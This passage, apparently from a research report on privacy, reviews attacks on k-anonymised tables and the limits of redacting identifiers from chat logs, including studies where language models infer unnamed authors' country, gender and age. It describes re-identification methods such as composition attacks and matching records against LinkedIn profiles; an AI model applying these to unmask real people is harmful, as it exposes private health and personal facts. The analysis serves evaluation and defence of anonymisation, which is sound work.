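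Ganta and colleagues tried this **composition attack** on two sets of census records. From each set they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, made each sample 5-anonymous separately, and compared the lists of possible occupations for each shared person. The attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of these people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. It narrowed the list to at most four occupations for more than 60% of them in the first dataset and about 95% in the second. Some of these results may be too high, because the researchers assumed that the attacker always knows the target's group. With one of their grouping methods, a simple rule found the right group only about 70% of the time.

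Larger groups made the attack less effective. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness also helped, but many people remained exposed, because two varied lists can still have only one value in common. Both methods also made the groups much larger. In the larger dataset at k = 10, groups averaged about 45 people under plain k-anonymity, about 450 with ℓ = 5 added, and nearly 1,300 with t = 0.4.

No publisher can prevent this alone, since the second table may come out years later from an organisation it has never heard of. (Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a release, has losses that "compose predictably" across releases, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Curse of Dimensionality* (2025).)

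### What the generalising gives away

Publishers want to generalise data as little as possible, and Samarati and Sweeney's method includes this aim: a good release generalises no further than k requires. A reader who knows this can learn something from how the data was generalised. *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing*, by Wong, Fu and colleagues, demonstrates this with an example of seven records.

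Two men, Andre and Kim, were born in November 1930, and five other people in the table were born in December. The publisher wants no more than half of any group to have HIV. It releases all seven records under the label "November or December 1930", with two cases of HIV among them. Andre's chance of having HIV appears to be 2 in 7.

A reader with a list of everyone's birth months can infer more. The publisher would have left the months alone if both groups had met the rule, so at least one group must have broken it. Even if both HIV cases were in the December group, only two of its five members would have HIV, which the rule allows. Andre and Kim's group must therefore have broken the rule, which means they both have HIV, because more than half of a group of two is both people.

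In this **minimality attack**, the decision to merge the groups depended on the diagnoses and so revealed them. Cormode, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Minimizing minimality and maximizing utility*, attribute the problem to publishers who try too hard to minimize information loss. Wong and colleagues propose forming the groups without looking at the sensitive column, so that the merging reveals nothing about who is ill.

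That works against the HIV example, but Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, found that blurring can leak even when the publisher treats every column as a quasi-identifier. His smallest example has four people and two yes-or-no columns, "old" and "rich". Two of the people are neither old nor rich. The other two are old, and the publisher has hidden whether they are rich to make the table 2-anonymous. If both were rich, or neither, their rows would already have matched and the publisher would have had nothing to hide, so exactly one of them is rich. The reader can then restore the hidden values, which makes each old person's row unique again.

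Cohen calls this **downcoding**, because it moves values back down from vague to precise. It needs no outside list of names. He proved that for every k there are datasets on which downcoding defeats any method that generalises along a fixed hierarchy, such as city, country and continent, and never generalises more than necessary.

One of his proofs uses data that fall into natural clusters. Suppose a group of ten records has nine typical ones and one odd one. The publisher can print a narrow range in columns where the odd record resembles the rest, but must print a wide range for all ten where it differs. An attacker can therefore use the wide ranges to tell exactly which columns set the odd record apart. With enough columns, the attacker can almost always narrow down at least three-eighths of the entries in a fixed share of all the records. In a second proof, the attacker recovers nearly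 everything, but the data are much more contrived.

The attacker also has to know roughly how the data are distributed. Cohen had not yet tried the attack on real anonymisation software, and as far as he knew, none of the common free packages guarantees minimal generalisation. He replies that even a contrived counterexample shows that the protection rests on an unstated assumption about the data. That seems right, and it rules out k-anonymity as a guarantee that holds for every table, but the counterexample gives little idea of the risk to a particular hospital file.

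### When there are too many columns

The staff file had two quasi-identifiers. Each additional one splits the groups further. Aggarwal (2005) worked out how quickly the groups shrink to single records in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*.

Suppose the publisher is drastic and reduces every column to two ranges, a lower half and an upper half. With d columns there are 2^d possible combinations. If the columns are independent, the formula for being alone, exp(−n/B), applies again with B = 2^d. For the United States, taking n as 300 million, this gives:

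| Columns, each cut to two ranges | Chance of being the only person who fits |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01% |
| 28 | 33% |
| 30 | 76% |
| 35 | 99% |

Starting with the whole world's population instead of the American one allows only about four more columns. Aggarwal likewise puts the point where grouping fails between 25 and 35 columns, even for k = 2, the weakest possible requirement.

Real columns overlap, so people are less scattered than this. But a dataset holds far fewer people than a country, which makes each person more likely to be unique. In Aggarwal's test on 10,000 artificial, clustered records, almost all were unique once he used more than 45 columns, even though each column had only two ranges. In simulated shopping data, the share of customers with a match dropped quickly once an attacker could know roughly 15 to 20 items.

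The publisher could instead merge each record with the one most like it and accept whatever ranges result. Aggarwal showed that this also fails when records have many columns. As the number of columns grows, the distance from a record to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest one, so merging two similar people blurs the data almost as much as merging two people at random. The publisher then has to suppress most of the columns or give up on k-anonymity.

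Thirty yes-or-no facts is not many for a chat log. The pharmacist's five messages already reveal at least five, and her log has about 195 more messages. Most such facts also split the population far from evenly, which isolates her faster.

### What k-anonymity still does

Defenders of k-anonymity can fairly say that much of this criticism concerns protections it was never designed to provide. Samarati and Sweeney set out to limit linking, and their rule does so when a table has few columns and is released only once. Nobody can link the pharmacist to her row in the staff file with better than one chance in three. Some of the critics agree. Ganta and colleagues say that their attack does not expose a flaw in schemes that weren't designed for independent releases, and Aggarwal accepts that generalising is useful when there are few quasi-identifiers.

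Cohen reports that practitioners also argue that the well-known attacks required rare skill and succeeded only against data that had not been properly de-identified. He answered with a dataset covering 476,532 students from edX, the online course platform of Harvard and MIT. Specialists at the two universities, advised by their lawyers, had made the data 5-anonymous to comply with US student privacy law.

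The specialists had chosen 17 sets of quasi-identifiers and protected each separately. One set listed the courses a student had enrolled in. Each of the others held gender, birth year and country, along with the student's enrolment and number of forum posts in a single course. Combined, the 17 sets made 33,925 students unique. Many students had left their gender or birth year blank, which makes a match doubtful, but 9,125 were unique even after Cohen allowed for that. The set of enrolments was not 5-anonymous even by itself, probably because a later step had deleted some of the rows from its groups.

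Cohen then paid $119.95 for a month's subscription to LinkedIn, where people list the courses they have passed. He looked for 135 of the most recognisable students and matched three. The edX data revealed that each of the three had also enrolled in a course and not finished it. He is 90 to 95% confident in the matches, but his university's ethics board did not let him contact the students to check. The search took no special skill, and although three matches out of 135 is a modest yield, it refutes the claim that nobody can be re-identified when careful experts follow the regulations.

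Even if Cohen had found nobody, that would have answered only question B, whether a reader can name the people in the data. Suppose an operator sorts its users by town, job and age range, releases only logs that share those details with at least two others, and hires testers who fail to name anyone. The staff file could pass the same test and still disclose the pharmacist's depression to any colleague who knew she was in it. Passing a test that counts only the people it names therefore does not show that a release is safe from attribute disclosure.

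To cover question A as well, an auditor has to measure how much the data improves a reader's guesses about the people in it. With a table, that means choosing the sensitive column and comparing its distribution in each group with its distribution in the whole table, as t-closeness does, but a chat log has no such column. Researchers have adapted k-anonymity to text, but in a message like the one about Tuesday mornings, the same few words can both narrow down who wrote it and hint at what she is keeping private.

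## Removing identifiers from free text, and where the table model stops fitting

The operator can remove names from a table by deleting the name column. In a chat log, names can appear anywhere in the text, so software has to find them first. The usual method, **redaction**, is to find each span of text that identifies someone and delete it or replace it with a label.

### The steps of redaction

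Suppose the pharmacist's message of 20 April originally asked for a "short email to Morag", and another message gave her mobile number. A typical system would work in five steps:

1. Pattern rules pick out strings with a fixed format. A British mobile number, for example, has eleven digits and starts with 07.
2. An entity recogniser labels words as people, places or organisations. This is a model that has learned from text in which humans marked the names. The words "short email to" make it likely that a person comes next.
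3. A language model rereads the text for anything the first two steps missed, such as a nickname or a password in mid-sentence.
4. The software deletes each span it found, or replaces it with a label or an invented name.
5. People read a sample of the results and look for mistakes.

Microsoft's free toolkit Presidio looks for identifiers using pattern rules and entity recognition, then replaces the ones it finds. It gives each possible match a confidence score, which nearby words can raise, so digits after "call me on" can score higher than the same digits alone. The operator sets the minimum score for masking. Microsoft warns in the documentation that Presidio may not find all sensitive information.

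The choice of label also affects how much a reader can learn. The pharmacist's stripped log uses NAME for everyone, so a reader can't tell whether the person who signed February's email also received April's. Numbered labels (NAME_1, NAME_2) would show whether they were the same person. That would make the log more useful to researchers, but it would also let any other reader learn more about the people in her life.

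### Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small free model that works like an entity recogniser but uses more context. In one pass through the text, it assigns each token (a word or part of a word) to one of eight categories or to none. The categories are people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

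In its release post, OpenAI reports 94% precision and 98% recall on a benchmark of artificial text. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with it includes harder tests:

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Artificial text in six European languages | 98% |
| Passwords and keys in computer code | 97% |
| Artificial medical and legal questions | 80% |
| Short English examples, with a clue before the detail | 86% |
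| The same, with the clue after it | 71% |
| The same, with no clue | 58% |

Without a clue such as "this is my home landline number", the model found 22% of dates and 32% of phone numbers. It missed more than half of addresses even when a clue came first. In tests in 13 other languages, recall ranged from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese.

Fine-tuning the model on a tenth of the medical and legal training set raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 54% to 96%. OpenAI uses its own fine-tuned version internally, so the published scores may not reflect how well OpenAI removes identifiers from ChatGPT logs.

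The release post says Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool", and according to the model card, it often keeps context that isn't strongly linked to a person. Even if it worked perfectly, it would leave most of the information about the pharmacist in her log, though it might mask Calderwick if it treats a town as a private address.

OpenAI's example shows both kinds of error. The filter masks the names and contact details in a work email, but it also masks a product's launch date, which is not personal information. It leaves the subject line and the rest of the message, so any colleague who received the email would recognise it.

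### What 98% recall means for a whole log

The 98% figure is measured per token, so a tool gets partial credit for masking half a name. When OpenAI scored whole spans instead, F1 on the same benchmark fell from 96% to 93%. But the pharmacist needs to know whether any identifier remains anywhere in her log.

Suppose her log mentions names, numbers and addresses 50 times, and the tool catches each mention with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of them is

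0.98^50 ≈ 36%

Nearly two in three such logs would still contain at least one identifier. To have a 95% chance of removing every identifier from a log, the tool would have to catch 99.9% of mentions.

In practice the misses aren't independent, because a tool that fails to recognise an unusual name will probably fail on it again. In the extreme case, all 50 mentions are of one name and the tool catches either all of them or none. Then 98% of logs come out clean, and the other 2% show the name 50 times. The real share of clean logs is probably between 36% and 98%, and some people's names are missed more often than others'. OpenAI says its model tends to miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions.

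*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) counts a name as protected only if the tool masks every mention of it, because a name that appears four times is still readable if the tool catches only three. It also scores direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers separately, since missing a full name does more harm than missing a nationality.

Software can easily fix some of these misses. Once it has recognised "Morag" anywhere in the log, it can search for every other "Morag", though this won't find "Mo" or "my boss".

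People who review a sample of logs can catch systematic mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If 1% of logs still contained a name, reviewers who read 300 random logs would have about a 5% chance of finding no names. A release of 100,000 logs could therefore still contain about 1,000 with names, even if reviewers found none in a sample of that size.

An operator can always raise recall by masking more, but this can make the remaining text less useful. In January 2026 a US judge told OpenAI that it had over-redacted 20 million ChatGPT conversations to a "frankly mindboggling" degree and had to quickly redo the work with fewer redactions (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*).

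### What readers of redacted chats receive

WildChat is a public dataset of a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Its creators removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details using Presidio together with an entity recogniser and their own rules. They kept each user's country and state but replaced each IP address with a consistent code, so researchers can link conversations that came from the same address.

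LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 language models, with names replaced by numbered labels such as NAME_1. The paper describes the removal of personal information as a best effort. The licence also forbids users of the dataset to identify anyone in it or infer sensitive facts about them, so the dataset relies on users' compliance to protect personal information the redaction may have missed.

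Contractors who review ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI see redacted chats too. Cox revealed in September 2026 that this programme, Project Lily, employs hundreds of people, who may read whole conversations. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI uses Privacy Filter to do this.

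OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through, especially in shorter sessions, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). This fits the test results, since a short chat contains fewer clues.

The reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. Constantin says the summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Tech Times UK also lists hobbies and background data.

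The summary may matter more than the missed names. A reviewer who saw only the pharmacist's question about her pension would learn that someone on band 7 was thinking of working fewer days. A summary could add that she works in a hospital pharmacy, lives in Calderwick and has twins, which she mentioned in separate conversations over several months. According to Tech Times UK, reviewers check whether answers address the question and avoid things like condescension, flattery and too many emojis. Much of that doesn't seem to require a profile of the user.

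The reporting shows what reviewers can see, but not how often they recognise anyone. With hundreds of reviewers and more than 900 million users, a reviewer must rarely come across a colleague's chat. But reviewers can learn something private about an unnamed person without already knowing them.

### What a log lacks

k-anonymity works on a table partly because the publisher can list the columns. The hospital's staff file had two quasi-identifiers, job and age. Nobody could have listed the pharmacist's in advance, since a bus route and a child's taste for beige food became identifying details only when she wrote about them. Even the 18 types of identifier in US health privacy rules are, as Pilán and colleagues note, far from a complete list.

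*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no one could specify what software should redact from free text, because whether a phrase is private depends on its context. That seems right for deciding what counts as private, but software can still follow a narrower instruction, such as removing phone numbers.

Even a familiar attribute has no standard form in text. The staff file lists her job as "Pharmacist", and software can count the rows with that value. In the log, her job appears only through clues such as "aseptic unit", and another pharmacist would leave different ones. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) gives this variety of wording as a reason k-anonymity is hard to apply to text. Omissions are also ambiguous, because a log that never mentions children may still belong to a parent.

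In the staff file, each person had one row, so three matching rows meant three people. But three conversations about aseptic units may all come from the same pharmacist. An operator who counted conversations would then think three people matched when only she did.

One log can also expose several people. The pharmacist's contains the twins' birthday and, before redaction, Morag's name, though none of them agreed to be in it. The pharmacist's partner may have borrowed the laptop to ask a question, and she may have written the letter about the 14 bus for a neighbour. A reader who assumes every fact is about her will sometimes mix details of different people into one false profile.

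The staff file also kept the quasi-identifiers separate from the medical condition, so the hospital could make job and age less specific and leave the condition exact. The message about Tuesday mornings can't be divided this way, because the same 12 weeks of absences identify her to whoever writes the rota and suggest medical treatment to everyone else.

Free text is also harder to coarsen. An operator can make an age or a town vaguer in steps, but "one of them only eats beige food" has no obvious broader category. The assistant's reply may repeat the detail in different words, so the operator would have to change both consistently.

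The remaining details can also reveal what the coarsening removed. If the letter to the council says "a town" instead of Calderwick, it still describes a place with 60,000 people, one hospital and a number 14 bus. If the software masks "saturday" in the message about the twins, the message's date still places their birthday within about a week.

### Style, language and accumulation

Some information in a log isn't confined to a span of text that software can delete. The pharmacist writes in lower case, shortens Wednesday to "weds" and gives instructions without a greeting. These habits run through every message and remain even if the software removes every name and place. Pilán and colleagues treat hiding an author's style as a separate task from redaction, and note that systems built for it typically produce scrambled collections of words instead of readable documents.

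The language someone writes in can also help identify them. If the pharmacist asked one question in Welsh, that would exclude most of Britain's pharmacists. And a redaction tool that works less well outside English would be more likely to miss a name in that message.

Other information builds up gradually across messages. A filter that processes each message separately would flag little in any of the five, because the risk comes from reading them together. Privacy Filter can process long texts, but each of its eight layers attends to only 128 tokens on either side, so information can travel at most about 1,000 tokens in each direction, far less than eight months of messages.

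OpenAI tested a simpler version of this problem. A user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, then much later gives the number with only that code word. The model detected the number less often as the distance between the two statements grew. OpenAI attributes this to too few such examples in training. That is plausible at short distances, but beyond 1,000 tokens the model's design would prevent it from connecting the two statements.

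### Adapting k-anonymity to text

Chakaravarthy, Gupta and colleagues tried to restore the missing structure in *Efficient Techniques for Document Sanitization* (2008). They proposed **K-safety**, which relies on a database listing the terms associated with each person who needs protection. A document is K-safe if the terms it shares with any one person's list also appear together on the lists of at least K other people. If only the pharmacist's entry contains both "aseptic unit" and "twins", the software has to delete one of them from the document.

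This replaces the table's columns with a database, which has to contain everything a reader might know. The hospital could list its employees' departments, but it wouldn't know about the beige food. Samarati and Sweeney left the same gap when they assumed that the publisher had chosen the right quasi-identifiers.

**t-plausibility**, from a paper of the same name by Anandan, Clifton and colleagues (2012), replaces words with broader ones so that at least t specific texts could have produced the result. If "aseptic unit" becomes "hospital unit", which could mean 20 things, and "chemo orders" becomes "medicine orders", which could mean 30, there are 20 × 30 = 600 possible texts.

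But most of those 600 combinations make little sense. Aseptic units prepare chemotherapy, so a reader who guesses one half of the message can often guess the other. The count is informative only if the combinations are about equally believable. Someone must also have already marked the words that need replacing.

A third approach, C-sanitize, assumes that a reader knows whatever is on the indexed public web. The software can search the web for that knowledge, but the assumption leaves out what the ward manager knows from work. Pilán and colleagues write that such methods offer stronger guarantees than ordinary redaction but tend to treat a document as a bag of separate terms and ignore how context changes what a term reveals.

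Their own benchmark uses 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, in which twelve law students marked personal information and decided what to mask to conceal one named person per judgment. Only 4.4% of the 155,006 mentions they marked were direct identifiers. They classed another 63% as quasi-identifiers that needed masking and left about a third in place. A tool that removed every direct identifier and nothing else would therefore miss most of what the students thought needed masking.

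The students often disagreed about whether a phrase was a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or harmless. Their agreement scored 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because masking either the town or the job might be enough. The benchmark keeps each student's choices instead of treating one set as correct, so "recall" on quasi-identifiers measures agreement with particular people's judgment.

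The benchmark also relies on an assumption that fits court judgments better than chats. The students had to pretend that the published judgment was not available online, since searching for a phrase from it would have undone all the masking. Text from chat logs can also exist elsewhere, and in practice nobody can assume that it doesn't. The pharmacist asked for an email and a letter to send, and the ward managers and the council may still have copies with her name at the bottom.

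The other assumption is that the person who needs protection is described in the text but didn't write it, so her writing style doesn't matter. In a chat log, she is usually also the author.

### Meaning that survives redaction

Xin and colleagues compared facts instead of words to measure what information remained after redaction. They used conversations from WildChat and patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A language model broke each record into single facts. The attacker had reworded versions of three of these facts about the target and searched the redacted records for the one closest in meaning.

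The attacker found the right WildChat conversation 97% of the time before redaction and 82% of the time after Microsoft's commercial Azure tool had removed the identifiers. For the exam patients, the rate fell from 92% to 79%.

The researchers then scored how much of the original record's information the attacker could get from whatever record the search returned. For both datasets, redaction lowered the score only from 85% to 74%. The three known facts alone would have given the attacker about 35% of the information for WildChat and 20% for MedQA, so most of what the attacker learned came from the released records.

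On a measure based on matching words, the redacted exam patients scored as 73% protected, compared with 26% on the measure based on meaning. But the *unredacted* patients also scored as 71% protected on the word-based measure, mainly because the attacker's paraphrased facts no longer matched the original text. A company that relied on such a measure could easily conclude that its data were safe before redacting anything.

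The 74% covers all the information in a record, most of which nobody would want to remove from a useful dataset, so it doesn't mean that 74% of people's secrets leaked. The attacker also starts with three true facts about the target and knows that the target is in the data. A colleague or friend is more likely to know these things than a stranger. Such an attacker usually knows the target's name already, so finding the record attaches the name to it and reveals the rest of its contents in one step.

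If the researchers used the public version of WildChat, as seems likely, Presidio had already redacted their "unredacted" conversations. The drop from 97% to 82% would then be the effect of a second round of redaction.

Stronger methods protected privacy better but made the data less useful. When a language model rewrote the conversations to hide eight attributes such as age and occupation, the attacker still found the right conversation 65% of the time. Artificial patient descriptions from a model trained with differential privacy revealed only about a tenth of the original information. But a model that used these descriptions to answer the exam questions got 42% right, slightly worse than the 44% it got with no description.

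Models can also still infer personal attributes of unnamed authors after redaction. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on Reddit-style text in which redaction with Azure's tool reduced a model's accuracy in guessing these attributes only from 65% to 41% on one dataset and from 61% to 50% on another.

### What carries over from tables

The reasoning behind Sweeney's test doesn't depend on columns. Harmless details still become identifying in combination, as the count of Calderwick's pharmacists showed.

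An attacker's outside knowledge matters at least as much for free text as it did for tables. In the MedQA and WildChat tests, the attacker gained the most from learning a second fact about the person, and less from further facts. A friend of the pharmacist knows far more than two facts about her, and a redaction tool has no way of determining which ones.

Composition works almost the same way in chat logs as in tables. WildChat's address codes and ChatGPT's memory summaries both bring together details that were harmless in separate conversations. Two releases of the same log can also compose. Suppose an operator redacts the pharmacist's log with two different tools, each with a 36% chance of catching all 50 mentions, and releases both copies. Someone who holds both can read whatever either tool missed. If the tools err independently, the chance that no mention is exposed falls to 13%.

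## Testing what can be inferred about the unnamed author

To find out what can be inferred about an author from a log stripped of identifiers, a tester has to make guesses and check them against the truth. Testers can score a redaction tool against words people have marked for removal, but nobody can mark every clue to a fact the author never stated, since a clue may be a habit spread across 200 messages.

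### The steps of the test

1. Choose the attributes and the possible answers before reading any logs.
2. Get the true answers from the authors, for example through a survey.
3. Strip the logs exactly as the operator would before handing them over.
4. Score the guess that someone would make without the logs, such as the most common answer every time.
5. Give each log to a language model and ask it to guess.
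6. Compare the two scores, and count the errors separately for each group of authors.

A tester who also runs step 5 on the original logs learns how much removing the identifiers helped. Without that comparison, the test shows only whether inference is still possible.

Skipping step 4 can make a useless attack look impressive. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) examined attacks on tables in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* In these attacks, someone who knows most of a person's record tries to fill in a missing value using a model trained on that record. In three of four comparisons on census and hospital data, always guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks. For race in the census data, that guess was right 78% of the time, while two of the attacks were right 6% of the time.

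Overall accuracy can also barely change when a model exposes a few people to much greater risk. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are having weekly hospital treatment, as the pharmacist's Tuesday mornings might suggest. Answering "no" for everyone is right 98% of the time. A model that picks out 25 users and is right about 15 of them is 98.5% accurate, only half a percentage point better. But each person it picks out has a 60% chance of being in treatment, compared with 2% for users overall. Jayaraman and Evans therefore recommend measuring how often an attacker's most confident guesses of a sensitive, uncommon value are right.

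### Where the method came from

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) introduced this use of language models in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked models to infer eight attributes of the users, including location, age, sex and income. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction. GPT-4 inferred that the commuter was in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre.

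GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The researchers worked out the "true" answers from the Reddit users' comments, sometimes with the help of forum names and web searches, rather than getting them from the users. They were confident enough to use 1,066 answers, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for eight attributes and 520 people. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers when those readers had found a clue, not the share of a typical person's attributes that a model can discover.

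Staab and colleagues compared GPT-4's accuracy before and after anonymising the text with Microsoft's Azure tool. They masked places, organisations, dates, ages, numbers and even words like "husband", which goes well beyond removing direct identifiers. Accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell most for the easiest answers, from 85% to 44%. For the hardest, it fell only from 69% to 62%, though those percentages fit a sample of 13 answers, in which the difference would be a single guess.

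### Guesses from 1,057 ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella ran the test on real chat logs. Their final sample had 456 donors in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only what the users had written, without ChatGPT's replies, and had it predict each user's country, gender and age bracket. They got the true answers from the donors and the platform that recruited them.

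The researchers used weighted F1, which combines precision and recall. The table adds accuracy, the share of users for whom the answer was right.

| Attribute | Accuracy of the most common answer | Model's accuracy | Weighted F1 of the most common answer | Model's weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 66% | 76% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 40% | 52% | 0.23 | 0.51 |

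The gains look larger in F1 than in accuracy because always guessing the same group scores zero for every other group. For gender, F1 rose by 0.24, but the model was right about only 10 more people per hundred. For country, it was right about 38 more per hundred, although the prompt didn't list the four possible countries.

The researchers also trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning classifier, on word counts, writing style and topics. It scored 0.52 for country, 0.64 for gender and 0.48 for age. Llama was only slightly better than this much simpler tool at inferring age, though XGBoost was trained on other donors' answers and Llama was given none.

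Larger models did better. In a preliminary check on 100 users, accuracy on gender rose from 62% for a model with 8 billion parameters to 76% for the Llama model with 70 billion. The smallest model did no better than always guessing "man". Zaman and Garimella caution that commercial models might infer more or might refuse to answer. Since Llama-3.3 dates from 2024, commercial models that don't refuse seem more likely to infer more. An operator can't recall a log it has handed over, so the log has to withstand inference by later models too.

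### How early the clues appear

The researchers ran the model on the first 5% of each history, then the first 10%, and so on. After filtering, 5% of an average history is about 40 messages, about a fifth as many as in the pharmacist's log. With the first 5%, accuracy was already 73% for gender and 59% for country, but 43% for age, barely better than the constant guess.

They also recorded how much of the history the model needed before it settled on the right answer. For both gender and country, the median was 5%, the smallest amount tested. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the calculation leaves out people for whom the model never settled on the right answer, and a model that always said "man" would also be right within 5% for every man. The figure for women was 20%, which is more informative because a model that always said "man" would never be right about them.

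Giving the model more of a history didn't always make it more accurate. Accuracy on age fell to 43% when the model was given 65% of each history, then rose to 53% at 70%. For Brazilians, accuracy on country fell from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it. So the operator can't assume that a short excerpt is safer than a whole log, at least for attributes that show up early.

### What the filter left in

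Before the test, another run of Llama removed messages in which users described themselves. Its instructions covered age, gender, family role, religion and background, with "As an Indian" as one example. They did not mention location, so a question about cheap flats in Lagos could have stayed in and made the country obvious.

It is unclear whether any other step removed place names. The introduction mentions entity recognition as part of the clean-up, but according to the more detailed methods section, the researchers used it only to audit what people disclose, and only on English messages. However, the filter seems to have removed more than its instructions required. It flagged 34.5% of all messages, and 11% of those were mainly about location.

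The researchers found that the model tended to answer "United States" when a user wrote fluent English without local words, currency or regional markers, which suggests that such clues remained in other users' chats and helped the model get their countries right. The country result therefore doesn't show that a model can infer someone's country after every place name is gone. It is still relevant to a stripped log, which keeps place names that aren't part of an address, such as Calderwick in the pharmacist's log.

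Writing in Portuguese also reveals a lot about a donor's country. If all the Brazilians and nobody else wrote in Portuguese, a rule that guessed "Brazil" for Portuguese and "India" for everything else would be right about 63% of the donors and score a weighted F1 of about 0.49, close to XGBoost's 0.52. A fair baseline for country should include this rule. The rule works better here than it would elsewhere because the sample contained nobody from Portugal or Angola.

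But language explains only part of the result. Among the 852 donors from the other three countries, the model was right 81% of the time, while always answering "India" would have been right 54% of the time. The model also misplaced 38 of the 205 Brazilians after reading everything, although Zaman and Garimella describe Portuguese as a clue that nothing could override.

The filtered histories differ from stripped logs in two ways, which have opposite effects on how easily a model can guess gender and age. If entity recognition was used only for the audit, some users' own first names may have remained in emails they asked ChatGPT to write. A first name often reveals gender, and an operator would have removed it. But the filter also took out statements such as "I am 25" and "as a mother", which an operator who removes only direct identifiers would leave in. The audit found about 6,300 messages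 that mainly revealed an age, or five to six per donor, so a model would probably guess age much better from a stripped log than the 52% it achieved here.

Removing a third of the messages, including most of the obvious ones, did not prevent inference. The study has no results for the unfiltered histories, so it can't show how much the filtering reduced inference.

### Chats compared with searches

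For 212 of the Indian donors, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories, and answers to more questions. They ran the same model on each source separately. The scores are weighted F1:

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google Search | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
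| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Zaman and Garimella conclude that chats and searches are about equally useful for profiling but reveal different things. People search for prayers by name, which makes their religion easier to infer, whereas they explain their studies and work to ChatGPT at length.

Some of these differences are tiny. Google's lead on gender amounts to about three more women identified out of 38. The table also has no baselines. Because 82% of this group were men, always guessing "man" would score 0.74 for gender. About 80% of Indians are Hindu. If the same was true of the donors, always guessing "Hindu" would score 0.71 for religion, the same score the model got using their chats. The model's high score for religion may therefore not depend on anything in the chats.

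### People the model got wrong

The errors were concentrated in particular groups. Llama classified 165 of the 360 women as men and gave no usable answer for another 14, but it classified only 56 of the 697 men as women. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It missed a quarter of the Nigerians and nearly half of the Pakistanis.

The researchers asked the model to explain each guess and studied 600 of the explanations. Four assumptions recurred: technical subjects suggest a man, technical skill suggests a Westerner, fluent English suggests an American, and current interests suggest someone young. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. A more direct test would be to change one detail, such as replacing a question about Linux with one about cooking, and check whether the guess changes.

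The model's errors about nationality are also more varied than the paper's summary suggests. The model misplaced about 140 Nigerians and Pakistanis, and the summary says they were taken for Americans or Britons. But the model answered the United States or Britain for only 113 people in the whole sample, so at least 27 of the misplaced Nigerians and Pakistanis must have received some other answer, probably "India" in many cases.

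A wrong guess keeps the true attribute private but can still do harm. An advertiser that mistakes a woman for a man because she asks about Linux may never show her a job ad targeted at women, and a lender could price a loan on the wrong belief that the borrower is 28. Zaman and Garimella did not measure such consequences, but they are right to count errors as a harm separate from exposure. A tester who reports only accuracy would treat every error as a success for privacy. If removing identifiers makes a model less accurate but companies keep acting on its guesses, some users will be harmed by wrong guesses instead of by exposure.

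### One conversation about mental health

Inferring an author's attributes may not require months of messages. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested single conversations with about 12 user messages each. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude play each person in a chat with GPT-5.4. They told Claude to be brief, treat personal details as private and deflect questions that felt too sensitive. A separate run of GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and guessed 21 attributes, with up to three guesses for each.

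On average, it guessed nine of the 21 attributes and got about seven right on the first try, a third of the profile. Counting all three guesses, it got 41% of the profile right. In the most revealing conversation, it recovered 15 attributes within three guesses, 11 of them on the first. The resulting profile described a married 43-year-old mother with a master's degree who treated patients in a hospital and had been diagnosed with anxiety and depression. If a stripped log contained that conversation, a colleague might need very little else to recognise her.

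The headline figures need careful reading because the study reports no guessing baseline, and three guesses are sometimes enough to guarantee success. For example, one attribute was the result of a distress questionnaire with three possible levels, so any model that lists all three must include the right one. This attribute also counts towards the finding that 239 of 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute, so that finding was nearly guaranteed. The model's first guess at the distress level was right 65% of the time. Chance would give 33%, because the researchers had drawn equal numbers from each level.

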